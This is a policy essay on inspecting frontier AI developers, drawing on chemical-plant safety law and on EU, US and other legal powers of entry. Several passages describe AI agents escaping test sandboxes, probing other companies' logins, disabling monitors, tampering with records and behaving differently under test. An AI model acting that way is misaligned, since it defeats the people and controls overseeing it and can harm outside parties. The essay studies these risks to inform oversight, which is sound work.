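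External emergency planning is the least discussed gap. Chemical sites have to consider their neighbours, and authorities must identify groups of sites where an accident at one could set off another elsewhere in the group. Hugging Face was a neighbour of OpenAI in this sense, and so was Services Australia, where OpenAI's warning sat in a mailbox for tip-offs. Keeping a list of emergency contacts and testing it once a year would cost almost nothing.

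### An escape from a test environment, step by step

Suppose a frontier developer were subject to an AI version of Seveso III. Its board approves a prevention policy that commits the company to isolating all hacking tests from the internet and makes a named executive responsible for those tests. California already requires large developers to publish a framework that could include such a policy.

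In February, before the tests begin, the company submits a safety report. In one scenario, an agent reaches the internet. The company argues, with evidence for each claim, that a firewall will block outside connections, that a monitor will raise an alert within five minutes if one gets through, and that the engineer on call can stop the test without asking anyone. It also attaches an emergency plan with phone numbers for the national cybersecurity agency and the main companies that host AI models and code. Under present law, a developer might write most of this down, but for an internal model no official would have to read the argument and respond to it.

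Officials make their routine visit in April and test the three claims. The firewall and the monitor work when an engineer demonstrates them. But two of the five engineers on the rota say they would wait for a manager before stopping a test. The officials list this in their conclusions, and the company puts in writing that the engineers may stop a test themselves.

On 2 June an agent finds a way out through a server that downloads software packages, and tries a few passwords on another company's login page. The monitor raises an alert after four minutes and the engineer stops the test. The passwords didn't work, so this is a near miss. A simple copy of Seveso III would leave a gap here, because the Directive's duty to inform the authority applies to major accidents. For near misses, it relies mainly on the company's own records, which inspectors can check later. An AI version should make the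 company report this event at once, because otherwise officials may never hear of it. Current AI laws would probably let the company keep it private.

The report leads to a non-routine inspection on 4 June. The officials have the company preserve its logs, and they discover that an engineer added the package server in May so that agents could install tools. Nobody reviewed the safety report before making this change, which is the breach. Knowing about the breach is more useful than knowing about the escape, since skipping such reviews could open other escape routes.

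In response to the officials' conclusions, the company replaces the server with a fixed collection of approved packages, adds the new route to its scenario and tests the firewall again. Because the breach was important, the officials return within six months to check. An entry in a shared database prompts other developers to look at their own package servers. If the company had refused to close the route, the officials would have had to prohibit its hacking tests, though the rest of its work could have continued.

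The sequence carries over well to AI, but the deadlines are too long. A four-month deadline running from 4 June would end on 4 October, and by then the company may have stopped using the model. In July OpenAI resumed testing two days after its responders dealt with a compromised service. An AI version would need conclusions within days or weeks, and a rule that a test that fails in this way may not restart until someone outside the team agrees. Reviewing the safety report every five years would also be far too slow, so most revisions would have to follow changes to the system.

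Because this case is invented, it was easy to make the April visit useful. A real company might have overlooked the package server in February, and inspectors who started from its report might have overlooked it too.

### How far the chemical plant resembles an AI developer

Ten tonnes of chlorine is a meaningful threshold because chlorine is equally poisonous at every site. Computation is a rougher measure, partly because the danger from a model also depends on the tools and permissions a company gives it.

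Chemical emergency plans are also hard to apply to AI because each one is written for a particular site. Authorities can even decide that a site needs no external plan if an accident there couldn't have serious effects beyond its boundary. But an AI agent can cause harm anywhere it can connect to, and a thief can copy a model's full weights without removing the original.

Chemical regulators also have far more accidents to learn from. The 62 major accidents of 2019–2022 amount to roughly one per site every 700 years. If five frontier developers had major accidents at that rate, they would have one between them about every 140 years. Even at ten times that rate, a regulator would wait 14 years, on average, for a single case. A regulator therefore can't judge from accident counts whether AI supervision is working, and would have to learn from near misses, such as the many escapes of 2026.

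Finally, unlike chemicals, AI models can respond to the safety measures around them, for example by tampering with their records or behaving differently when they suspect a test. Developers therefore have to argue in their safety reports that their evidence would hold even if the model had changed its behavior because someone was collecting evidence.

These differences are a strong reason not to copy the chemical rules in detail, but a weaker reason to reject the general approach, which governments adopted partly for hazards that no rulebook could list. The poison at Seveso was an unintended by-product of an uncontrolled reaction, and the present Directive covers substances that a process could foreseeably generate if it went out of control. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen recommended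 that each operator produce a safety case for its installation instead of just complying with detailed rules. A Seveso safety report is much the same kind of document, and so is the case that Belfield suggests developers make before large training runs.

Safety cases suit a field in which the company knows more than the regulator. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but that their incentives don't match the public interest. If both are true, it makes sense for the developer to write the safety case and for someone else to challenge it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) draws on existing regimes, including Britain's rules for major-accident sites and railways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes work on domestic AI safety regulation as "quite optimistic" about building on proven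 frameworks. One proposal it covers, "affirmative safety", would require developers to show that they keep certain risks below set thresholds.

That optimism seems premature, because a safety case can be no more reliable than the science behind it. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Karnofsky points out that AI risks are broader and vaguer. In 2024, Karnofsky looked at the risk that models might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and found no case studies, no statistics for estimating frequency, and no proven safety programmes on which to base standards. The incidents of 2026 provide some case studies of agents escaping from tests, but hardly any failure rates.

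Suppose each of the three safeguards in the escape scenario fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But an agent clever enough to get past the firewall may also be able to disable the monitor and hide what it did from the engineer. If one in ten of the agents that get past the firewall can do this, the chance of total failure is at least one in a thousand (0.01 × 0.1), a thousand times higher. Nuclear engineers also worry about failures with a common cause, but they have decades of data on them. No one has comparable data for AI agents, and the proportion able to defeat all three safeguards could change with the next model.

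Safety cases can also fail when the science is adequate. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recently completed safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because its writers assumed the aircraft was safe after its long record of flying and treated the work as a paper exercise. *Catastrophic Liability* raises the same concern about AI, calling for rules that reward real engagement with emerging risks over superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures.

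Officials who read safety cases need to tell a real argument from one written only to meet a requirement. Several companies told Salvi and colleagues that where an authority lacked knowledge, it asked for more measures and proof, or rejected sound methods it didn't recognise. An inexperienced AI regulator could make the opposite mistake and accept a weak argument because the document is impressive.

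For now, a safety case should serve as a list of claims for inspectors to test, not as proof that a model is safe. Some of these claims are about ordinary engineering and management, such as whether a test cluster has a route to the internet, whether a monitor covers it and who may stop the test. Inspectors can check these claims with today's methods, and the claims are closely related to what went wrong in 2026. Claims about what a model would do if it had the chance are much harder to check, so developers should have to mark them as unproven and explain which safeguards would still work if they were false.

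## Who may lawfully enter, question and copy

Officials can enter a developer's premises to check its claims only if the company lets them in or the law gives them a right to enter. The European Union has the most explicit powers of entry, including for unannounced inspections, but these cover AI products rather than the underlying models and apply only within the Union. The United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, has no law giving officials a right to enter their offices to check AI safety. The Constitution would allow such a law, though officials would probably need a warrant whenever a company refused them entry.

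### Two sets of powers in the EU

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system. GPT-5.6 Sol is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI builds on its own models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises both under different articles.

| Power | Models (Articles 91 to 93) | Systems built on the provider's own model (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | Yes | Yes |
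| Examine the technology | Yes, including source code and weights | Yes |
| Enter premises | No express power | Yes, within the EU |
| Question staff during a visit | No express power | Yes |
| Seal rooms and records | No express power | Yes, during the inspection |
| Order a company to keep its data | No express power | Yes |
| Restrict or withdraw the product | Yes | Yes |

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the Office's powers over models escalate. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can demand technical documents and other information. If these are insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint experts to do it. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw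 the model from the market.

A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of turnover. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives this figure, which matches Article 101 of the Act. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for refused requests, but that figure comes from Article 99, where it applies to misleading answers about AI systems.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, officials evaluating a model can ask for its weights, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what they looked at, a protection that embedded evaluators on company-managed laptops lack.

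When appointing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This could count against METR and Apollo Research, which know developers' internal systems well because they have had such contracts.

In April the trade association CCIA Europe asked for stronger rights of defence in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation* (2026). The final regulation gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. It also lets the provider's outside lawyers and experts read the unredacted file, with some exceptions. But in urgent cases, if the Commission sees an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

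Even complete access to a model would leave inspectors without much of what they need. If the rules had clearly covered OpenAI's internal research model, officials could have demanded to run it, which METR's investigators could not do. But the officials would have had no express power to walk in and ask the on-call staff why the test continued after the alert of 27 June.

### What Article 75a adds

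Article 75a gives officials that power for AI systems. The European Parliament and Council added it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which was meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. The article has applied since August. Parliament passed the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

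The article covers systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from the same corporate group, and systems within very large online platforms. It has exceptions, including some systems that police and banks provide. The main consumer products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fall within the first category.

During an inspection, officials may enter business premises, examine and copy records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms or files. They may also order a company to retain data. If they find a breach, the Office can recover its full costs from the company. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compares the inspection powers to those in competition law, under which Commission officials have raided suspected cartels for decades.

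Article 75a imports the power to carry out "unannounced on-site inspections" from a law on product checks, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). The word "unannounced" does not appear in the article itself. The AI Office must tell the company the purpose of the inspection, the possible fines and the company's right to go to court, but it can do so on arrival. It must tell the national authority about the inspection beforehand.

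A company might argue that it has a right to more warning. The product law normally requires authorities to give a business at least 10 working days to be heard before they take a measure or decision against it, and the AI Act extends this right to companies under Article 75a. A court would probably reject this argument when applied to inspections, because a 10-day hearing period would make the power to arrive unannounced pointless. The right also has an exception for urgent cases. No court has yet ruled on the argument.

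Officials can inspect without first opening a formal investigation, so they can make routine visits as well as visits prompted by suspicion. If the company resists, the national authority must help the officials, with the police if necessary. The Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, that would be up to €5 million for each day it kept the inspectors out.

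The biggest weakness is that the article lets the Office enforce obligations "in relation to" AI systems, whereas the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to models. If officials want to know whether a hacking test of an unreleased model had a route to the internet, they can't safely enter on the pretext of checking a chatbot's labels and then search for the test logs. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice annulled two inspections because the Commission had told its inspectors in advance about a separate suspicion that the first inspection order did not cover. But in *Dow Benelux* (1989), the court allowed the Commission to open a new inquiry based on evidence that officials had come across by chance.

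### Judges and borders

In some EU countries, officials need a judge's authorisation to enter business premises. Under Article 75a, the AI Office must apply for one where national law requires it, and may apply as a precaution elsewhere. The judge checks that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. To do this, the judge may ask the Office why it suspects an infringement, how serious the infringement would be and how the company is involved.

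The national judge may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's case file. Only the Court of Justice can review whether the decision to inspect was lawful. This division stops 27 countries' courts from each developing their own test for AI inspections, but it means a company will usually get a full review only after the officials have left. A random visit might also be awkward to defend before a national judge who asks about suspicions, even though the article doesn't require suspicion.

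The right of entry covers only premises "located in the Union". The older product law's list of powers has no such limit, but under a recital in the 2026 regulation, the Office may not use a general power to get around the limits of a more specific one. So the Office can't use the product law to inspect premises outside the Union, such as offices in California.

EU officials might be able to reach records that a company keeps in the United States if it has an office in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in Dublin, and officials inspecting them could examine data whatever medium it is stored on. The product law's separate power to demand documents applies wherever a company keeps them. A dispute under a different EU law suggests that the courts may be sympathetic to such demands. In 2024 the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security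 scanners, and asked for employees' mailboxes held on servers in China. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, but that was a preliminary ruling, and a mailbox is much easier to hand over than a frontier model's training logs.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, in letters titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August.

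The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking how they protect models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It sent the other set, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too.

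The 2026 incidents prompted more specific questions. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office some documents, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests in October, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked for more, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

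Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

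Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but begin to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. That reading would let the Office investigate an escape, but it would help much less with inspecting the test beforehand, when an inspection could still prevent the escape.

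The procedural rules are also incomplete. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules for cases about AI systems. Under the draft, six kinds of investigative step would restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

### The American cases on inspection

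The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches, including those by safety inspectors. The Supreme Court worked out how it applies to inspections in a series of cases about ordinary businesses and homes.

The series began when Roland Camara refused to let San Francisco housing inspectors into his home without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Court sided with Camara but made the warrant fairly easy to get. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in a particular place. For an inspection warrant, the city could rely on reasonable general standards, such as the time since the last inspection or the condition of the area, without suspecting a violation in Camara's home.

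On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the rule to the private areas of businesses. Norman See had refused to open a locked warehouse for a fire inspector. The Court held that the inspector needed either consent or a warrant.

*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) is the most useful case for anyone drafting an AI law. Congress had authorised workplace safety inspectors to enter businesses without a warrant, and an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho turned one away. The government argued that requiring warrants would ruin the surprise. The Court disagreed, because an inspector could get a warrant *ex parte* (without the company present or informed) and then arrive without further notice. The inspector could justify the warrant by showing that the business had been chosen under a neutral plan.

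The Court has exempted a few "closely regulated" industries from the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts and set three conditions for such searches. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors enough to substitute for a warrant. For example, the statute can require notice to owners that inspections will happen and restrict the time, place and scope of those inspections.

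The Court read this exception narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck this requirement down by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Hotels needed licences and had to follow many rules, but this did not make them closely regulated in the Court's sense. The majority added that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed a clear and significant risk to the public.

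### Why frontier AI may not be closely regulated

A government lawyer could use that last point. A company that gives hacking tools to models without safeguards creates a risk to outsiders, as Hugging Face discovered, and frontier development is arguably more dangerous than running a junkyard. The industry is also small enough that every company would know the rules.

On the other side, the AI industry has little history of close regulation. The main state laws are new and mostly require companies to publish or report information, and federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. Decades of licensing didn't make hotels a closely regulated industry, so a few years of transparency rules are unlikely to be enough for AI. The government would also struggle to show that warrantless inspections were necessary, because an AI regulator would need only a few dozen warrants a year, far fewer than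 a safety agency that might object to the paperwork for thousands of sites.

Congress could therefore avoid the dispute by requiring a warrant whenever a company refuses entry. Suppose a statute required a federal office to inspect each frontier developer twice a year, on randomly drawn dates, and again after any serious incident. An official would take the statute, the record of the draw and a list of systems to a judge on Monday. The judge would check that the visit followed the plan and that the list was not too broad. The official would arrive with the warrant on Tuesday morning, without notice to the company. For a visit after an incident, the official would describe the incident to the judge instead of presenting the record of the draw.

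An agency that wants only records can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, but the recipient must be able to challenge it before facing a penalty. That delay gives the company time to alter or delete records. In *Patel*, the Court said that an officer who suspected tampering could guard a hotel's register until a hearing. The equivalent remedy for an AI developer would be an order to freeze its logs while the two sides argued over who could read them.

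A state could pass a similar law but would have to check its own procedures. California already has inspection warrants for matters such as fire, health and labour safety. If a business has refused entry, officials must normally give it 24 hours' notice before using the warrant, unless the judge finds that they need to act immediately. An AI law that borrowed this procedure unchanged would lose much of the surprise.

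Congress could also require a licence to train the largest models and make inspections a condition of it, much as nuclear operators accept resident inspectors as a condition of running a reactor. But courts do not let governments require licence holders to give up any constitutional right, so the inspections would still need sensible limits.

### What American law and the current proposals provide

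California, New York and Illinois have passed the main state laws on frontier AI, and none of these laws clearly gives officials the power to inspect a developer's premises. California and New York will rely on what the companies report. State attorneys general can demand documents through subpoenas, as Alabama's did after the Hugging Face incident, but a subpoena doesn't give them the right to enter a company's offices. The auditors whom Illinois requires may well work on site, but they are not officials, and an audit arranged by the company is unlikely to be unannounced.

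The Defense Production Act of 1950, a federal law, comes closer than any of these. On its text, the president can gather information about industries important to national defence by inspecting premises, taking sworn testimony and demanding reports. The Biden administration used it to require reports on large training runs, and a future president could try to use it for inspections. But the inspections would have to serve the Act's purposes, which concern industrial capacity and not AI safety, and a company that refused entry could still insist on a warrant.

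Auditors under the White House Accord enter by contract and can see only what the company agrees to show them. The Accord gives the government no right of entry, even if a company breaks its promise to hire an auditor. In that case, the government could criticise the company or threaten legislation.

Amodei's outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), would go further. It calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside frontier developers and a government power to block risky training. If Congress adopted it, evaluators would no longer need a developer's invitation to enter.

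Making private evaluators compulsory could subject their inspections to the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment to drug tests by private railways because federal rules had required or strongly encouraged the tests. A court could similarly decide that a legally required evaluator acts for the government. That wouldn't make the scheme unlawful, but the statute would need to define what evaluators may examine and give companies a way to object. Any inspection power that Congress might add through the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, or through a later bill would need the same provisions.

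### Silence and legal privilege

In the United States, people questioned during an inspection may refuse to give answers that could expose them to criminal prosecution, but companies have no such right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate the employee personally.

The right against self-incrimination would matter less than it seems in most AI inspections. An engineer who approved an exemption from monitoring has probably broken a company rule rather than committed a crime, and the right doesn't protect people who only fear losing their jobs. But nobody has to talk to an inspector unless a subpoena or a specific statute requires it. Anyone who does talk commits a crime if they knowingly make a false statement to a federal official on a significant matter.

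The EU gives companies slightly more protection. In *Orkem* (1989), another competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company answer factual questions and produce documents, but can't make it admit an infringement. So an inspector could require an answer to "Which clusters did the monitor cover in June?" but not to "Why did you fail to monitor them adequately, as the law requires?" Individuals have a stronger right, because the court held in *DB v Consob* (2021) that a person may stay silent if the answers could lead to punitive sanctions against them. Fines under the AI Act mostly fall on companies, so engineers could rarely rely on this either. Under Article 75c, the AI Office can impose daily penalties on a company to make it give correct and complete answers during an inspection.

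Legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, differs much more between the two systems. American privilege covers a company's own lawyers as well as outside firms. *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) extended it to what employees at any level tell those lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. The facts are not privileged, so an inspector can ask an engineer what happened on 27 June, but not what the engineer told the company's lawyer about it. The privilege belongs to the company, so an engineer who wants to share that conversation may need the company's permission.

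In EU competition cases, privilege covers only communications with independent lawyers who are entitled to practise in Europe. The Court of Justice excluded in-house lawyers in *AM & S* (1982) and confirmed this in *Akzo Nobel* (2010). If the same rule applies to AI inspections, which seems likely but is unsettled, an American general counsel's memo about an escape could be confidential in San Francisco but open to inspectors in Dublin. Privilege for an American law firm's advice would also be doubtful. This matters for technical investigations that lawyers commission, such as CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI.

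### South Korea, Britain and China

South Korea has a more direct power than the United States. Under Article 40 of its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the science ministry can investigate if it suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a complaint. Its officials can demand materials, enter a company's offices, and examine its books and documents. The ministry can then order the company to stop or correct the breach.

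The duties include risk management for the largest systems, so the power could apply to a frontier developer. A separate law on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice, but officials can skip the notice if they think it would lead to evidence being destroyed. The penalty is the weak point, because the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines.

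The United Kingdom relies mostly on agreement. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models with the companies' cooperation and has no statutory right to enter their offices. Other British regulators can enter premises for their own purposes. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the data protection regulator can require access to premises, without notice if it reasonably suspects certain breaches, and can ask a judge for a warrant. It could enter Google DeepMind's London offices to investigate the misuse of personal data, but not to find out whether an AI agent could escape from a test.

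Under China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, authorities may inspect the services. Providers must cooperate, give technical help, and explain the sources, scale and types of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. Separate police rules that took effect in 2018 allowed officers to enter internet companies' offices and machine rooms, question managers, and copy records on network security. On paper, these powers are broader than any in America. But the generative AI rules exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore leave much the same gap for purely internal models as exists in Europe, although the police powers may cover those models' security.

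### A San Francisco office tomorrow morning

Suppose a frontier developer in San Francisco learns tonight that one of its internal AI agents has broken into another company's servers. The agent has stopped, and nobody is hurt. Which authority could lawfully enter the developer's office tomorrow?

The EU's AI Office cannot enter a developer's premises outside the Union. It can request information or, if the developer has an office inside the Union, such as in Dublin, try to inspect that office. California's Office of Emergency Services might receive a report within 15 days if an incident meets the state's high threshold, but the state's frontier AI law gives it no right to visit. New York's law doesn't apply until January. An auditor under the Accord or an embedded evaluator can enter only with the company's permission.

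The FBI could enter a developer's office with a search warrant if it persuaded a judge that a crime had probably occurred and that the office held evidence of it. Unauthorised access to a computer is a federal crime, but generally only if someone intended it, and a company can plausibly say that it never intended its agent to escape. The case would be easier to make if staff had known what the agent was doing and let it continue. The FBI would be looking for evidence of a crime, and might have little interest in whether the next test was safe.

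If an AI agent were still attacking a hospital, officials might be allowed to enter without a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment permits this in some emergencies. They would still need to know which machine to switch off, and no agency is responsible for finding that out in advance.

California's workplace safety inspectors currently have the clearest right of any officials to arrive unannounced, and state law generally forbids anyone to warn the company in advance. They could check the wiring, fire exits and storage of hazardous materials, but they would have no authority to ask about the agent.

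## What inspections cost and how they could be abused

Officials with the authority to ask about the agent could also learn some of the industry's most valuable secrets, take up engineers' time and make trouble for a company the government dislikes. The fifth premise of the argument for supervision is that these drawbacks are smaller than the harm prevented. Part of the fourth premise is also unsettled, because legal powers achieve little unless a regulator can hire people who understand what they are inspecting.

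### Secrets that inspectors could carry away

Developing a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but its weights can be copied onto a few hard drives. Methods and plans are even easier to take, because a person can remember them. An official who inspected several rival developers would know confidential information about all of them, which no employee of a single company would. A regulator that kept copies of such material would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

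Confidential information held by regulators is sometimes stolen. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which keeps examiners inside the largest American banks, disclosed that hackers had broken into staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that the breach began in 2023, and that JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by sending the agency less information electronically.

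The safeguards in the table come from Charnock and colleagues. The last column is an inference from how each arrangement works.

| Setting | Main safeguards | What they leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Patent litigation | The other side reads source code on the owner's secured computers at a lawyer's office, removes no copies, and has every session logged | Whatever the readers remember |
| European Central Bank inspections | Lockable room, read-only access, a scope fixed beforehand, and confidentiality agreements for outside team members | Notes and findings that go back to the supervisor |
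| International nuclear safeguards | Inspectors visit agreed "strategic points", the state may send someone with them, and it must consent to each inspector | What inspectors see at those points |

The patent rules would protect model weights well and methods badly. Inspectors rarely need a copy of a model, since they can run it on the company's machines. But a developer might spend months discovering that one training method works and nine others don't, and an inspector could remember that result after a single meeting.

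Nuclear safeguards protect methods better because inspectors never see most of the plant. But tighter limits on what inspectors see also tend to hide more faults. For example, an AI developer that could negotiate the list of strategic points, the places inspectors may visit, might leave out the cluster that runs its hacking tests.

Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator who must wait before joining a competitor may pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who can often move to one immediately. This argument is good, especially in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a rival. It is less convincing for an official who has seen inside several companies.

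Courts can also order the disclosure of confidential information. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A law on AI inspections would therefore have to specify who can obtain the inspectors' notes and for what purpose.

A regulator can reduce the amount of information that could be stolen from it by leaving most evidence with the company. For example, inspectors could take only a cryptographic hash of each log, a short code computed from the log that would be different if anyone edited it. They could later use the hash to check that a log the company produced was the original, or at least to prove that a deleted log had existed. This would not protect what inspectors remember, which is probably the largest remaining risk.

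### Whether governments can hire the inspectors

Officials who can't follow an engineer's explanation have little choice but to believe it, and most people who could follow it work for the companies. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

| Body | Staff | Pay | Authority over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
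| EU AI Office | More than 140 in 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit | $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025 job postings, with little tax | Fines, access to models, some powers of entry |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical | Up to about £145,000 in 2025 job postings | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Unclear | Normal federal ceiling of just under $200,000 | None of its own; voluntary agreements |

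The EU staff total comes from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the EU salaries and the British headcount, and reports that technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn seven figures.

Only some of the AI Office's staff supervise companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that enforce the AI Act together had 71 people in the summer of 2026, and that about 40 more posts are expected during 2027. These are probably mostly the same posts as the 38 that McNeil (2026) reported in July in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

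Estimates of what the Office needs are higher. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. If the Commission fills every new post, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027 and would then have to grow by 13% a year to reach 160. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in those units. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction like the EU or the US could need hundreds of auditing staff. They scaled up from regulators in other industries according to revenue, and they call the result a rough approximation.

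A bottom-up estimate gives a similar figure. The Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people on each of the most important bank groups. At that ratio, five frontier developers would need 75 to 100 people, plus lawyers and managers. If 100 experts cost $500,000 a year each, including overheads, the total would be $50 million. Five companies with revenue of $5 billion each could cover that with a fee of 0.2% of revenue. Governments can afford inspectors, but civil service pay scales may not let them offer such salaries.

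Pay isn't the only obstacle to hiring experts. Transformer reports that the AI Office took months to hire people, lost some candidates while they waited, and could employ only EU citizens. The British institute could hire people of nearly any nationality and started with more than twice the money. It recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and at least two people left the AI Office to join it. This is fairly good evidence that a government can attract experts if it changes its rules. Britain has more experts than the EU as a result, but it lacks the EU's powers of entry.

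CAISI's instability is better documented than its size. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that senior officials had fired a new director within days of the appointment. The director had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's staff had also reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring.

OpenAI proposed in June that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release, but that developers be allowed to release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a rule binds companies only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff to meet its deadlines.

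Inspectors' skill may matter more than their number, since one METR employee found real faults at Anthropic in three weeks. METR had only about 30 staff, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), though its work is much narrower than the AI Office's. The competence part of the fourth premise therefore looks achievable. Britain has come closest to meeting it, and the United States had not met it in the summer of 2026.

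### Staff time, delay and competition with China

Nobody seems to have published what it costs a frontier developer to host inspectors. Charnock and colleagues list the work involved, such as vetting visitors, escorting them and preparing laptops, and note that much of it resembles taking on a new employee.

As a rough estimate, suppose four officials visit for a week and each occupies two employees full-time. That takes 40 days of staff time, and lawyers, interviews and preparation might add 20 more. At $5,000 a day per employee, or more than $1 million a year, the visit would cost $300,000. Four visits a year would cost $1.2 million, about as much as leaving 25,000 rented chips idle for one day.

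Delaying a model's release would cost a developer much more than the staff time spent on an inspection. Ball argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up. If that period lasts three months, each week of delay uses up about 8% of it. An inspection that doesn't delay training runs or releases would avoid nearly all of this cost, but a rule requiring officials to approve them could be very expensive.

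Inspections could also save developers time and money by preventing incidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had temporarily slowed model development and suffered "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figure, so we can't compare the cost of that incident with the cost of inspections.

Critics also warn that any burden on American developers helps China. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, although closely supervised American banks did not grow more slowly than similar banks that were less closely supervised. If American developers lead by six months, and inspections delay them by one week a year while Chinese developers lose no time, the lead would last 26 years. If a permission rule delayed them by two months a year, the lead would last three years. A thief who copied the weights of the best model could erase much of the lead in a day, so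 inspectors who found weaknesses in a developer's security might well help protect that lead. The worry about China is a reason to keep inspections from delaying work and to choose inspectors very carefully.

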